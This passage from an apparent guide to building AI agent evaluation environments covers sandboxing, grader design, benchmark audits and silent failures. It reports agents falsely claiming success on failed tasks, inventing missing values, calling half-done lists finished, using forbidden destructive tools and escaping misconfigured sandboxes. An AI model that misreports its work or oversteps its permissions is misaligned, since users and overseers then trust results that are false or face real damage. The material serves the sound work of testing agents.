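3. It sets the clock and the random seeds. The newer exchange rate dates from 25 January, so on a clock that reads 20 January it would lie in the future, and a careful agent might reject it. One Agent-Diff task mentions an event "this Saturday", which is a different date every week on a normal clock. The services, the agent's computer and the instructions should all use the same date. The clock should also advance a little with each call, or all new records will have the same timestamp. The seeds fix the environment's random choices, such as new record numbers. They leave the model's own variation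 alone, because repeated runs are supposed to measure it.

4. It issues limited credentials. An Agent-Diff agent writes a placeholder where a password would go, and a proxy, which is a program that relays its requests, takes care of authentication. The agent never holds a real password.

5. It runs the agent under the same step and time limits as in every other run.

6. It saves the end state and the trajectory. Agent-Diff copies every table before and after the run and works out which records the agent added, changed or deleted. The harness should also save the version of the model, the agent harness, the simulation and the starting data, or nobody will be able to repeat the run later.

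7. It destroys the copy, after checking that the saved files are complete.

An easy way to test the reset is to run these steps without an agent. The tables should be identical before and after, and any difference comes from the environment. A script that performs the correct solution should also pass twice in a row. This second test also finds missing data, which Kamiński and colleagues encountered when valid tasks failed because a file or table the tasks referred to was absent at evaluation time.

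### Running thousands at once

The team runs each of its 120 tasks five times, which makes 600 runs per agent, so comparing five agents takes 3,000 runs and about 90,000 calls. Running them one after another would take too long. But if 100 runs go at once and each calls the same service every five seconds, they make 1,200 calls a minute, and a live service that allowed 300 a minute per account would reject three-quarters of them.

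| Fault | Effect on the run | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The service refuses or delays calls | Error 429 ("too many requests") or empty replies, more often when more runs are active |
| Shared account | One run changes another run's data | A record changes between two reads, but the trajectory contains no write to it |
| Leftover data | The run starts with an earlier run's changes | The starting checksum differs, or the first search returns records that are not in the template |

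When Kamiński and colleagues first repeated their recorded calls, their parallel requests hit a rate limit and they lost nine of ten Wikipedia runs. They solved this by assigning each server to a single worker program, so no server received two requests at once.

Overload doesn't always produce an error message. While Kamiński and colleagues were generating tasks, an overloaded model provider sent back empty replies with code 200, which normally means success. Their software counted these replies as rejected tasks, and only 46% of the tasks passed the check. Once they treated empty replies as a reason to retry, 74% passed on their largest run. Testers should therefore count empty replies as well as errors. They can also check for overload by repeating some failed runs one at a time. If many more pass than in the same number of repeats under full load, overload probably caused some of the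 failures.

Shared accounts and leftover data can also raise scores, for example if the Meridian deal is already marked as won when a run starts. Giving each run separate tables prevents this inside the database, but data can also remain in files, a search index or the agent's long-term memory. Running the tasks again in a different order can reveal such leaks, because a task's pass rate shouldn't depend on which task came before it.

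### Keeping the agent contained

An agent under test will occasionally do something destructive that nobody asked for. Kamiński and colleagues found that the agent used a destructive tool the task forbade in 75 (0.9%) of the 8,496 DynamicMCPBench runs where one was available. At that rate, 600 such runs would include about five with a destructive call. Such a call does no damage when the tool's replies are replayed, but it could delete real files on a live account. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models in misconfigured evaluations had reached real organizations.

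Kamiński and colleagues require every server that can change data to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no effect on the outside world. When they repeat old calls on live servers, they skip those that can change data. Agent-Diff intercepts the agent's traffic and rewrites the addresses, so a message meant for the real Slack goes to a replica.

Rewriting works only for addresses the testers anticipated, so the network should block all other connections by default. Before each batch of runs, a script inside the environment can try to reach an outside address the team controls. The batch should start only if the attempt fails. Any live test accounts should contain no customer data or means of payment, and should be able to send messages only to addresses the team owns.

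### Checking a simulation against the real service

A simulation may reject calls that the real service would accept, so good agents fail. It may also accept calls that the real service would reject, in which case bad agents pass and the team finds out only when the agent starts work. To look for both kinds of error, the team sends the same calls to the simulation and to a test account on the real service, then compares the results.

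When a simulated tool is compared with the real one, both have to start from the same data, or a difference in the data will look like a difference in behavior. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on personal applications, matched the starting data for 14 simulated tools from the office suite Lark. The testers took 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. For each one, they worked out the state of the real service before the interaction and loaded that state into the simulation.

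The coded tools scored roughly three times as high as a simpler baseline on two measures of how closely the wording matched the real replies. The baseline gave generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. The codes matter because an agent may retry after one, search again after another and give up after a third. Similar wording is only weak evidence of accuracy, though, because two replies can agree in every word except the amount of the deal.

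Pysklo and colleagues compare the field names, data types, paging and error codes of their replicas with those of the real services. They also use a second agent to send the real services invalid and extreme arguments, which reveals errors that the documentation doesn't mention. These checks test format well, but a replica that returned the wrong customer in the right format would still pass. A stricter comparison also includes the values, except record numbers and timestamps that are bound to differ.

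To check whether a simulation reproduces a real service's side effects, the team has to read back the changed record and all related records after each write. For example, marking a deal as won in the real service might also set its probability to 100% and create a job for the billing team. The simulation might do neither and still reply "updated", just as the real service does, so comparing the replies would not reveal the difference. Once the team finds missing effects, it can either add them to the simulation or avoid tasks that depend on them.

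Even a clean result leaves some uncertainty. If 200 randomly chosen calls show no difference, the true rate of differences could still be about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of calls). At 1.5% per call, with independent differences, about 36% of 30-call runs would meet at least one:

$$1 - 0.985^{30} \approx 0.36.$$

Many of those differences would be harmless, and they would probably cluster in a few endpoints. The most heavily used endpoints, and any that agents use to change data, are worth testing more often.

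The most direct check is to run the same agent on the same tasks in both environments and compare the pass rates. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* includes such a comparison. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) shows why the check is worth doing. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. A simulated service could be similarly lenient, for example by processing a badly formed request as if it had been written correctly.

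Services change, so the team has to repeat these checks on a schedule and whenever a provider announces a new version. In July 2025 Box added an interface for organizing files into shared hubs. Without documentation, agents in the Agent-Diff tests averaged 54.1 points on tasks that used the new hubs and 73.1 on other Box tasks. Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on the hub tasks and 3.4 on the others. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that agents did worse on the hub tasks because most of the models had finished training before the interface existed, though the hub tasks may also have been harder. If they are right, a simulation that isn't updated for years will overstate agents' performance, because it will contain only endpoints that the models already know.

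The team still needs to keep each version of the environment unchanged while it compares agents, or the comparison won't be fair. It should give every update a new number and rerun at least one old agent whenever it switches versions.

### Generating simulated services automatically

Several recent projects use language models to write the code for simulated services in advance. That code produces the replies during a run, so they are more repeatable than replies a model makes up at the time. In *EnvFactory* (2026), one agent looks up real sources and outlines a service. A second agent designs the database, writes a Python function for each tool and makes the tools available through MCP. It then runs the code and revises whatever fails. *ToolVerse* (2026) starts from existing tool descriptions, generates a small database and the code for each set of tools, and checks the code with unit tests,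 short programs that each test one function.

These methods already produce more environments than AutomationBench has applications. *EnvSched* (2026) lists 85 from EnvFactory and 191 from a similar system called EnvScaler, while *Agent World Model* (2026) offers 1,000. All these projects aim to train agents. In *Agent World Model*, agents trained in the generated environments also did well in environments they had not seen, which suggests that the training is useful. But an environment can be useful for training without closely resembling any real service, whereas test results have to predict how the agent will behave on the real service.

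Generated code that passes its unit tests may still behave differently from the real service. A model can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, for example about how a service handles refunds, and only a comparison with the real service would expose it. Generated code is probably most useful as a first draft, as it was for MCPAgentBench's stubs, and people still need to review it and test it against real calls.

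Automatic generation also affects which services end up in the test. *ToolVerse* discards sets of tools that repeatedly fail its checks. This is a minor loss for training, but it matters more for a test, because the discarded services may be the ones with the most complicated rules, where agents are also likely to make the most mistakes. A team that builds a test this way should list the services the generator couldn't produce and write the important ones by hand.

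## Grading what the agent changed

The grader judges a finished run using its trajectory and the data saved before and after the run. Testers mostly use one of four methods, each of which fails in a different way.

### Four kinds of grader

A tester can compare the agent's calls with those made by a known correct solution. This needs little from the environment, but most jobs have more than one correct solution. If the reference solution created a contact and its phone number in one call, and the agent added the number in a second call, a strict comparison wrongly fails the agent. A looser comparison requires only that the reference calls appear in the right order, so the agent can pass whatever other calls it makes in between. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes such a run from a test of 555 customer-management tasks, in which the agent put the same $15.50 order through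 checkout twice. The checks on its actions, their order and its reply all passed. Only the check on the data failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

An end-state grader uses assertions to check the final data, regardless of how the agent produced it. Shepard and Salimans chose this method for AutomationBench because different API endpoints can often produce the same result. The grader makes mistakes in cases that the person writing the assertions didn't foresee. Damage to a record that no assertion mentions doesn't lower the agent's score, and a correct result in an unusual form can fail because AutomationBench relies on exact text matches. For example, the Meridian request doesn't prescribe a format for the amount. If the assertion checks for "$156,000", a notice that gives "USD 156,000" fails, although any reader would accept it.

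A full before-and-after comparison checks every record in every service and fails the run if it finds a change the task didn't call for. This catches unexpected damage, but it also fails runs over harmless changes that nobody thought to allow.

The fourth method is to have a language model read the run and judge it. Some requirements, such as a polite reply to an angry customer, need this kind of grading. But a judge that is given only the reply can't tell whether the agent issued a refund or only said it did. For four systems, Banerjee and colleagues found that grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points, compared with their full set of checks. Part of that gap may come from the full set being too strict, because the check on required calls alone failed 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks, and agents may have completed some of those by another valid route. A judge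 can also give the same run different verdicts on different days, and Pysklo and colleagues warn that judges can favor style over correctness. Banerjee and colleagues limit the problem by using their judge only for the content of replies, so it can't override the code that checks the data.

| Grader | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference list of calls | Extra or repeated calls that did damage | A valid route that the list doesn't contain |
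| End-state assertions | Damage to data that no assertion covers | A correct result in an unforeseen form |
| Full before-and-after comparison | Harm that leaves no trace in the data, such as reading a private file | Harmless changes that nobody listed |
| Model as judge | A convincing account of work the agent didn't do | A correct result that the judge misreads or finds too terse |

### What the six Meridian assertions catch

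Zapier publishes the six assertions for the Meridian task. Three are positive and three are negative.

| Assertion | A wrong action that fails it |
|---|---|
| The Meridian Corp deal is marked Closed Won | Marking Meridian Solutions as won instead |
| The executive team has a notice with the deal's name, $156,000 and Enterprise | Using the older exchange rate, which gives $132,000 |
| The support-escalation team has a notice with the same details | Overlooking the critical case on the parent account |
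| The vice-president of sales has no win notice | Trusting the December row, which puts the account in the Mid-Market tier |
| The small-business team has no win notice | Using the tier of an account with a similar name |
| The general sales team has no win notice | Sending the notice to the default address |

Shepard and Salimans included the negative assertions so that an agent could not pass by sending a correct notice to all five addresses.

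Suppose the agent marks Meridian Solutions as won, realizes its mistake, marks Meridian Corp as won and sends both notices correctly, but never changes Meridian Solutions back. All six assertions pass, even though the company's sales figures now include $150,000 from a deal that is still open. According to Zapier's explanation of the task, updating the wrong record means failure, but an agent that does so fails these six assertions only if it also leaves the right record unchanged.

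Two more negative assertions, one for each of the other Meridian deals, would close this gap. Shepard and Salimans use the same kind of assertion in a scheduling task where the agent has to add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of one meeting. Four of the task's 11 assertions check that decoy meetings keep their titles. But the task's writer has to think of each record in advance, and a simulated company may contain hundreds.

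### Comparing all the data before and after

Agent-Diff grades an agent using the full list of records it added, changed or deleted, so nobody has to predict which records it might damage. The task's writer describes the expected changes in assertions, each of which specifies a type of change, a table, the conditions the record must meet, and how many records should match. Any change that no assertion covers sets the task's score to zero, however well the agent did the rest. Pysklo and colleagues call this a closed-world rule.

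For the Meridian task, the author would expect one updated deal and two added emails. The faulty run above would produce this comparison:

| Change | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Meridian Corp deal: stage is now Closed Won | Expected |
| Meridian Corp deal: new time of last update | Permitted |
| New email to the executive team | Expected |
| New email to the support-escalation team | Expected |
| Meridian Solutions deal: stage is now Closed Won | None, so the run fails |
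| Meridian Solutions deal: new time of last update | Permitted |

The three negative assertions become unnecessary, because a notice to the vice-president of sales would be an added email that no assertion covers. Requiring an exact number of matches also catches duplicates. If the agent sent the executive team the same notice twice, an assertion that checks only whether the notice exists would pass, but one that requires exactly one new email would fail.

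Some changes are unavoidable. Updating a deal changes the time of its last update, and opening an email may mark it as read. Agent-Diff therefore lets a task's author list fields for the grader to ignore, and Pysklo and colleagues reviewed each task's list by hand. A team can draft such a list by running the reference solution and noting every change beyond those the task requires. A person should then review these changes one at a time, since a list that ignores too much hides damage. For example, if the customer database sets a deal's probability of closing to 100% when the deal is won, ignoring the probability field altogether would also hide an agent's changes to it on forty other deals. It is safer to expect 100% on the Meridian Corp deal and check the field for changes on all other deals.

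Comparing two copies can't show what happened between them. If the agent had marked Meridian Solutions as won and changed it back a minute later, the two copies would match, even though a real service might have sent an announcement in the meantime. The comparison also misses breaches of procedure that end in a correct result. Errors in an expected email are caught only if the assertion that checks its contents is strict enough. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) advise testers who search for a piece of text to guard against negation and against answers that list every possibility. For example, a notice that read "the deal is worth $132,000 or $156,000" would pass a search for the right amount.

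### Strict and partial credit

AutomationBench's official score gives no credit for partial work because, as Shepard and Salimans argue, businesses don't want partially completed workflows. Zapier also calculates the share of assertions that passed, but uses it only for debugging and training.

The Meridian task shows why that share is a poor main score. The score in the last column below counts only the positive assertions and is zero if any negative assertion fails.

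| Run | Strict | Share of all six | Positive only, zero after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | 3/6 | 0/3 |
| Marks the right deal and sends correct notices to all five addresses | Fail | 3/6 | 0/3 |
| Uses the older row in both sheets and misses the parent account | Fail | 3/6 | 0/3 |
| Gets everything right except the notice to support-escalation | Fail | 5/6 | 2/3 |

An agent that does nothing gets half marks, because all three negative assertions already hold when it starts. An agent that announces the deal to everybody also gets half marks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, deals with the first problem by removing credit for such "freebies" from its partial scores on AutomationBench. It still uses the strict pass rate as its headline result, and adds the partial score because the strict rate hides most of the change between versions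 of a model in training.

Negative assertions are generally easy to satisfy. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks forbid some action, argument or change. Across 16 systems, the agent respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs on these tasks but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. A score that combined these two rates would make the agents look much more capable than they are.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. In Agent-Diff, Grok 4.1 Fast earned 74.9% of the available assertion points and Gemini 3 Flash 73.8%, but Gemini completed 67% of tasks without error and Grok only 52%. Tasks with more assertions count for more points, so an agent can gain from partial work on long tasks. The two measures also differed when Pysklo and colleagues gave the agents documentation for the relevant service. The strict pass rate, which counts only tasks completed without error, rose by 7.0 points,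 while the weighted score rose by 2.4, too little to distinguish from no effect. The strict rate is the more relevant measure for a company that wants to leave work unattended. Partial credit is more useful for finding out whether a change helped on tasks the agent can't yet finish.

### Correcting for the grader's own errors

A grader is a measuring instrument, so its errors affect the score. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of successful runs that the grader wrongly rejects, and *b* the share of failed runs that it wrongly accepts. The observed pass rate is

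$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b.$$

Take 600 runs with *p* = 0.60, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05. The agent truly succeeds in 360 runs, and the grader passes 324 of them. It also passes 12 of the 240 failures. That makes 336 passes, or 56%. To recover the true rate from the observed one, solve for *p*:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.56-0.05}{0.85} = 0.60.$$

These errors also shrink the differences between agents. With the same *a* and *b*, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5, and even a perfect agent scores only 90%. At low scores, false acceptances do more harm. If AutomationBench's grader had accepted 5% of failed runs in April, nearly half of the passes behind Claude Opus 4.7's 9.9% would have been false. (There is no sign that it did, but this shows how little room a hard test leaves for a lenient grader.)

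To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to check some runs by hand without knowing the grader's verdicts. Passes and failures both need checking. Suppose that the team draws 100 of the 336 passed runs and 100 of the 264 failed ones, and gets these results:

| Grader's verdict | Share of all runs | Runs checked | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 56% | 100 | 96 |
| Fail | 44% | 100 | 14 |

The estimated true rate is 0.56 × 0.96 + 0.44 × 0.14 ≈ 0.60. *a* is the share of successful runs that the grader rejected, whereas the 14% in the second row is the share of rejected runs that were successful. Wrongly rejected runs make up 0.44 × 0.14 = 6.2% of all runs and successful runs make up 59.9%, so *a* ≈ 0.10. Wrongly accepted runs make up 2.2% of all runs and failed runs make up 40.1%, so *b* ≈ 0.06.

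With 200 checks, the estimate of the true rate is uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because a faulty assertion tends to reject every correct run of the same task. The team therefore learns more about the grader by checking one run from each of 100 tasks than by checking five runs from each of 20.

Real graders can be much less accurate than the one in this example. In the DynamicMCPBench review from the previous section, the reviewers disagreed with 230 of the grader's 461 rejections and 26 of its 514 acceptances. If the reviewers were right, *a* was about 32% and *b* about 10%, and a model that scored 53% had actually succeeded 74% of the time.

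The grader's error rates can also differ between agents. Suppose two agents both truly succeed in 60% of runs. One writes amounts as "$156,000" and the other often writes "USD 156,000", so the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the first agent's successes and 20% of the second's. With *b* = 0.05 for both, they score 59% and 50%. Correcting both scores with *a* = 0.10 would give about 64% and 53%, which widens the gap from 9 points to nearly 11. A team that compares agents should hand-check a sample from each of them.

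### What audits of two benchmarks found

The airline tasks in τ-bench show how poorly a widely used test can measure what it is meant to measure. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct end state for those tasks is the same as the starting state. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

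Many of the other tasks were also faulty. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of the 50 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had found errors in them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did their own audit and found errors in 25. Nine of those had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. For example, one tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

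The two audits agree on 20 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues flagged five that the Amazon team passed, and the Amazon team flagged four that Kirgis and colleagues passed. Careful auditors can evidently disagree about what counts as a broken task, so the "clean" set depends partly on whose list one uses.

Princeton publishes results for 13 agents on both versions, as Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These are the averages over the agents on each page:

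| Measure | All 50 tasks | Clean 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the rise in predictability to the removal of tasks with wrong answer keys, which made agents look overconfident when they were confident in a correct answer. Consistency probably stayed level because an agent that fails a broken task every time counts as perfectly consistent, so removing the broken tasks also removed some undeserved credit.

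When Kirgis and colleagues excluded their 25 flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks five times in a row. Such a low rate is consistent with the tasks being flawed, but very hard tasks would give the same result, and removing them would raise the average just as much, so the reason for excluding them has to come from reading them. Kirgis and colleagues checked each one by hand, although they began with those that almost no agent passed.

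Newer benchmarks have similar problems. SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can add features to existing software, and grades the result by running tests on the changed code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

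Most of the defects that OpenAI describes lead to false rejections. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, some instructions leave out requirements that can't reasonably be guessed, and other instructions are misleading. Other tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass. The engineers chose this as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigator agents chose it in 4.1%.

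Agents can pass some broken tasks. If they had failed all of them, no score could have exceeded about 70%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Lenient tests, leaked answers or lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain some of these extra passes. It would therefore be wrong to correct a score by dividing it by 0.7. The estimate of how many tasks are broken may also be too low, since OpenAI reviewed only the flagged tasks and did not count any defects in the other 445. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro earlier in the year as a replacement for another flawed benchmark, but withdrew that recommendation.

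### Auditing a task set

A team that builds or borrows a test can find most of these faults before it reports a score.

1. **Solve every task with a script.** The scripted solution that tests the reset also tests the grader, and Banerjee and colleagues required one to pass for all 555 of their tasks. A second solution that takes another route, or words its messages differently, reveals whether the grader accepts only its author's way of doing things.

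2. **Run agents that deserve to fail.** One should do nothing, and another should send every message to everyone. If either passes, the task needs another assertion. Where refusing is the right answer, the agent can record the refusal and the reason in a status field, so that an empty response no longer passes. Shepard and Salimans also trained models on AutomationBench to see which shortcuts they would learn, and then strengthened the grader against them.

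3. **Spoil the reference solution on purpose.** Make one mistake at a time: use the older exchange rate, mark an extra deal as won, send a notice twice. The grader should reject every version. For the Meridian task, this step would have exposed the unprotected Meridian Solutions deal.

4. **Look for odd results.** Tasks that no agent passes may be broken, especially if the stronger agents do worse on them than the weaker ones. Kirgis and colleagues used both signs. Tasks that every agent passes may have a grader that checks too little.

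5. **Read the runs.** For a failed run, Kirgis and colleagues ask whether the agent followed the policy and did what the user wanted. Only if it did both do they look for a fault in the task. Language models can do a first pass, but people have to confirm what they find. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had identified by hand, so it missed little but raised 12 false alarms. The team should read passed runs too, or it will find only the faults that lower scores.

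6. **Get independent opinions.** OpenAI's engineers formed their own view of a task before they looked at the automated analysis. A random sample of unflagged tasks should go to the same reviewers, to show how much the filter missed.

7. **Repair or remove the broken tasks, then regrade every agent.** If only the assertions were wrong, the team can apply the new ones to the saved end states without running the agents again. If it changed the request, the starting data or a tool, it has to repeat the runs. In both cases it should decide which tasks to remove before looking at how the removal affects the ranking.

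## Catching results that look right and are wrong

When a run crashes, the team knows that something went wrong, but the agent that used the older exchange rate for the Meridian deal completed every call, sent a tidy notice and reported that the job was done. In a test, an assertion catches this mistake because somebody worked out the correct amount beforehand. In live use, nobody has the correct amount to compare against, so the team has to find such errors in other ways.

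### Six errors that raise no alarm

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Right action on a lookalike record | A shop has two customers with the same name, and the agent changes the address of the wrong one |
| Outdated value | The agent converts the Meridian deal at 1.10 instead of 1.30 and reports $132,000 |
| Half-processed list | The agent answers seven of 12 customer emails and summarizes the job as finished |
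| Invented value | The agent can't find an invoice number, so it enters one in the right format |
| Write that never took effect | The agent orders a copy of a file at another site but gives the site's display name instead of its internal identifier. The service accepts the call and copies nothing |
| Untrue report of success | An airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database contains no refund |

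Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, saw the failed copy on a live storage service. The refund is an example from Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026).

These errors often occur together. Shepard and Salimans found that models frequently processed part of a list correctly and then reported the whole list as done. Models also guessed where data was stored, for example looking in the customer database for data that was in a spreadsheet, and didn't search methodically when a general search found nothing. An agent that hasn't found the right data may use an outdated copy or make up the missing value.

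### How often agents wrongly claim success

In the April 2026 AutomationBench runs, 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs ended with a claim of success, as did 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 84% of GPT-5.4's. Opus failed 90.1% of the tasks, so about 65% of all its runs ended with a false claim of success, while 9.9% succeeded. At most about 13% of Opus's success claims were true, assuming every successful run also ended with one. The same calculation gives a maximum of 10% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5.4.

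These figures are partly due to very hard tasks on which one wrong detail means failure. But higher scores alone wouldn't eliminate false claims of success. The leader in November passed 56% of tasks. If an agent with that score still claimed success on 72% of the tasks it failed, about 36% of its claims of success would be false.

False claims were less common on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failed runs and admitted failure or handed the customer to a person in 44%. The rest were unclear. False claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They made up about 6% of all runs, which is usually the more relevant figure for a company.

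False claims accounted for 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result. An independent check may discourage false claims, though Advani cautions that one domain with such a check isn't enough to establish the cause.

Newer models still make false claims. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) confirmed false claims on 17 of 97 professional tasks for Claude Opus 5 and on 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three other models in between. On a second set of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol made clearly fewer false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol. All these counts include any claim that was wrong, whether or not the agent knew it.

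Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, looked at what goes wrong in the data. They ran 11 models on 40 personal-assistant tasks with real calendars, mail, notes and reminders, and labeled every fault in the runs that didn't pass:

| Fault | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Write to an application missing, incomplete or in the wrong place | 95.4% |
| Output in the wrong format | 75.0% |
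| Wrong choice between sources, or records wrongly matched | 69.7% |
| Poor verification | 59.2% |
| Relevant information left out | 52.6% |
| Work unfinished | 49.3% |
| Output that nobody asked for | 44.1% |

The shares add up to 445%, so the average failed run had between four and five of these faults, and fixing only one of them would make few runs succeed. The 95.4% doesn't show how many failures were hidden, because an agent can leave out a write and report the omission. Liang and colleagues also had two of the models describe their changes in text instead of making them. The models' scores rose by 4.8 and 6.9 points, which suggests that grading the text alone would miss some failed writes.

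### Wrong values from working tools

Sometimes the error starts in a tool. A silent fault is a well-formed but incorrect tool reply with no error message, such as an outdated balance or a list with a missing entry. Two experiments have tested how agents respond to silent faults.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks involving files, travel bookings, share trading and similar work. Each run had at most one fault, and later calls worked normally. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. The fourth altered a correct reply, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A model judge that didn't know whether there had been a fault then read the call, the reply and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem.

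Of the 1,920 runs, 1,694 were usable, mainly because some agents never called the tool that was due to fail. Agents reacted to 91.3% of the explicit errors and 58.8% of the silent faults. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded. If they would have raised the same number of false alarms anyway, the silent fault itself caused a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining runs:

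$$\frac{0.588-0.268}{1-0.268} \approx 0.44.$$

A grader that checks only the final data would have missed most of the damage from silent faults. After a silent fault, 60.4% of runs ended with the same data as a fault-free run of the same model and task, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that the agent only reads changes its report but not the database. Tests with silent faults therefore have to check the agent's answer as well as the data.

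Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injected nine kinds of fault, and graded the answers. Across 2,100 runs, the models gave the correct answer in 19 to 68% of cases and a confident but wrong or unsupported one in 6 to 26%. In most of the remaining runs, they said they couldn't get the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%), but it gave a false answer more than three times as often.

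Incomplete data did the most harm. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. To isolate the cause, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only what the call returned:

| Reply | Correct | False answer | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no warning | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
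| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Instructions had little effect on silent faults in either experiment. Kraishan told two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and their reaction rate to silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but went from 38% to 40% on incomplete data, where an agent that hasn't detected the gap can't tell that the instruction applies.

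The two experiments' results on reasoning seem to conflict, but they compared different things. Kraishan compared pairs of separate models, and the share of faults that reasoning models reacted to was 9.3 percentage points lower than for sibling models without extended reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same model worked, and false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the agents could no longer write out their reasoning. Kraishan also counted only what agents wrote, so a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as missing it. Choosing the reasoning version of a model therefore doesn't guarantee better checking, but an agent that already writes out its reasoning should probably keep doing so.

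Neither experiment used the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. The gap between announced and silent faults is large enough that a team should measure both for its own agent.

### Planting decoys and false replies

A tester can plant a lookalike record in four steps:

1. Copy the correct record and change only the detail that separates the two, such as the customer's street.
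2. Arrange the data so that the agent's likely searches return both records. In some tasks, let the first search return only the wrong one.
3. Log whether the agent opened both records before it changed anything.
4. Add a negative assertion that forbids any change to the decoy.

The second step matters because agents depend heavily on what a search shows them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined what makes agents stop before a change they can't undo. When the only sign of a second matching record was the count a tool returned, most of the earlier agents made the change anyway. The newest models looked for another record only if a tool signaled that there was one.

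Decoys are only for tests, since nobody should add fake customers to a real database. In live use, the team can change the search tool to list every match, or to require a second detail and check it on the server. In a retail test where more than one customer matched, checking the customer's street kept the completion rate close to what it was with a single match, as long as the user knew the street and told the truth.

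The tester plants a silent fault by putting a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy in *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) makes the real call and then replaces part of the result with something plausible, such as an old summary, a figure in the wrong unit or a label attached to the wrong value. The tester must confirm that the replacement changes the correct answer. In the Kaynar experiment, the fault meant to return incomplete data changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, sometimes because the reply had only one row.

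### Reading back after each write

A program can catch a write that never took effect by requesting the record by its identifier and comparing each field with the intended value. If the service takes time to update, the program keeps reading the record until a deadline. This check works in tests and in live use, and needs only read permission.

The checking program should be separate from the agent. Orzechowski and colleagues asked seven models to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived. The checking program allowed 30 seconds for this, but the agents weren't told about the limit. In 23 of 56 runs the file hadn't arrived in time, yet the agents reported success in 21 of those, and in 20 of the 21 they had read something back. Six agents saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. Five assumed the copy existed because the copying job had been accepted, and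 four checked the total size of the folder instead of the file. In another five runs the file did arrive, but late.

The same experiment compared several ways of deciding whether a job was done, including a deletion task in which 16 of 56 runs failed:

| Evidence | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Good copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
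| No errors in the calls or the service's health | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model judge that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
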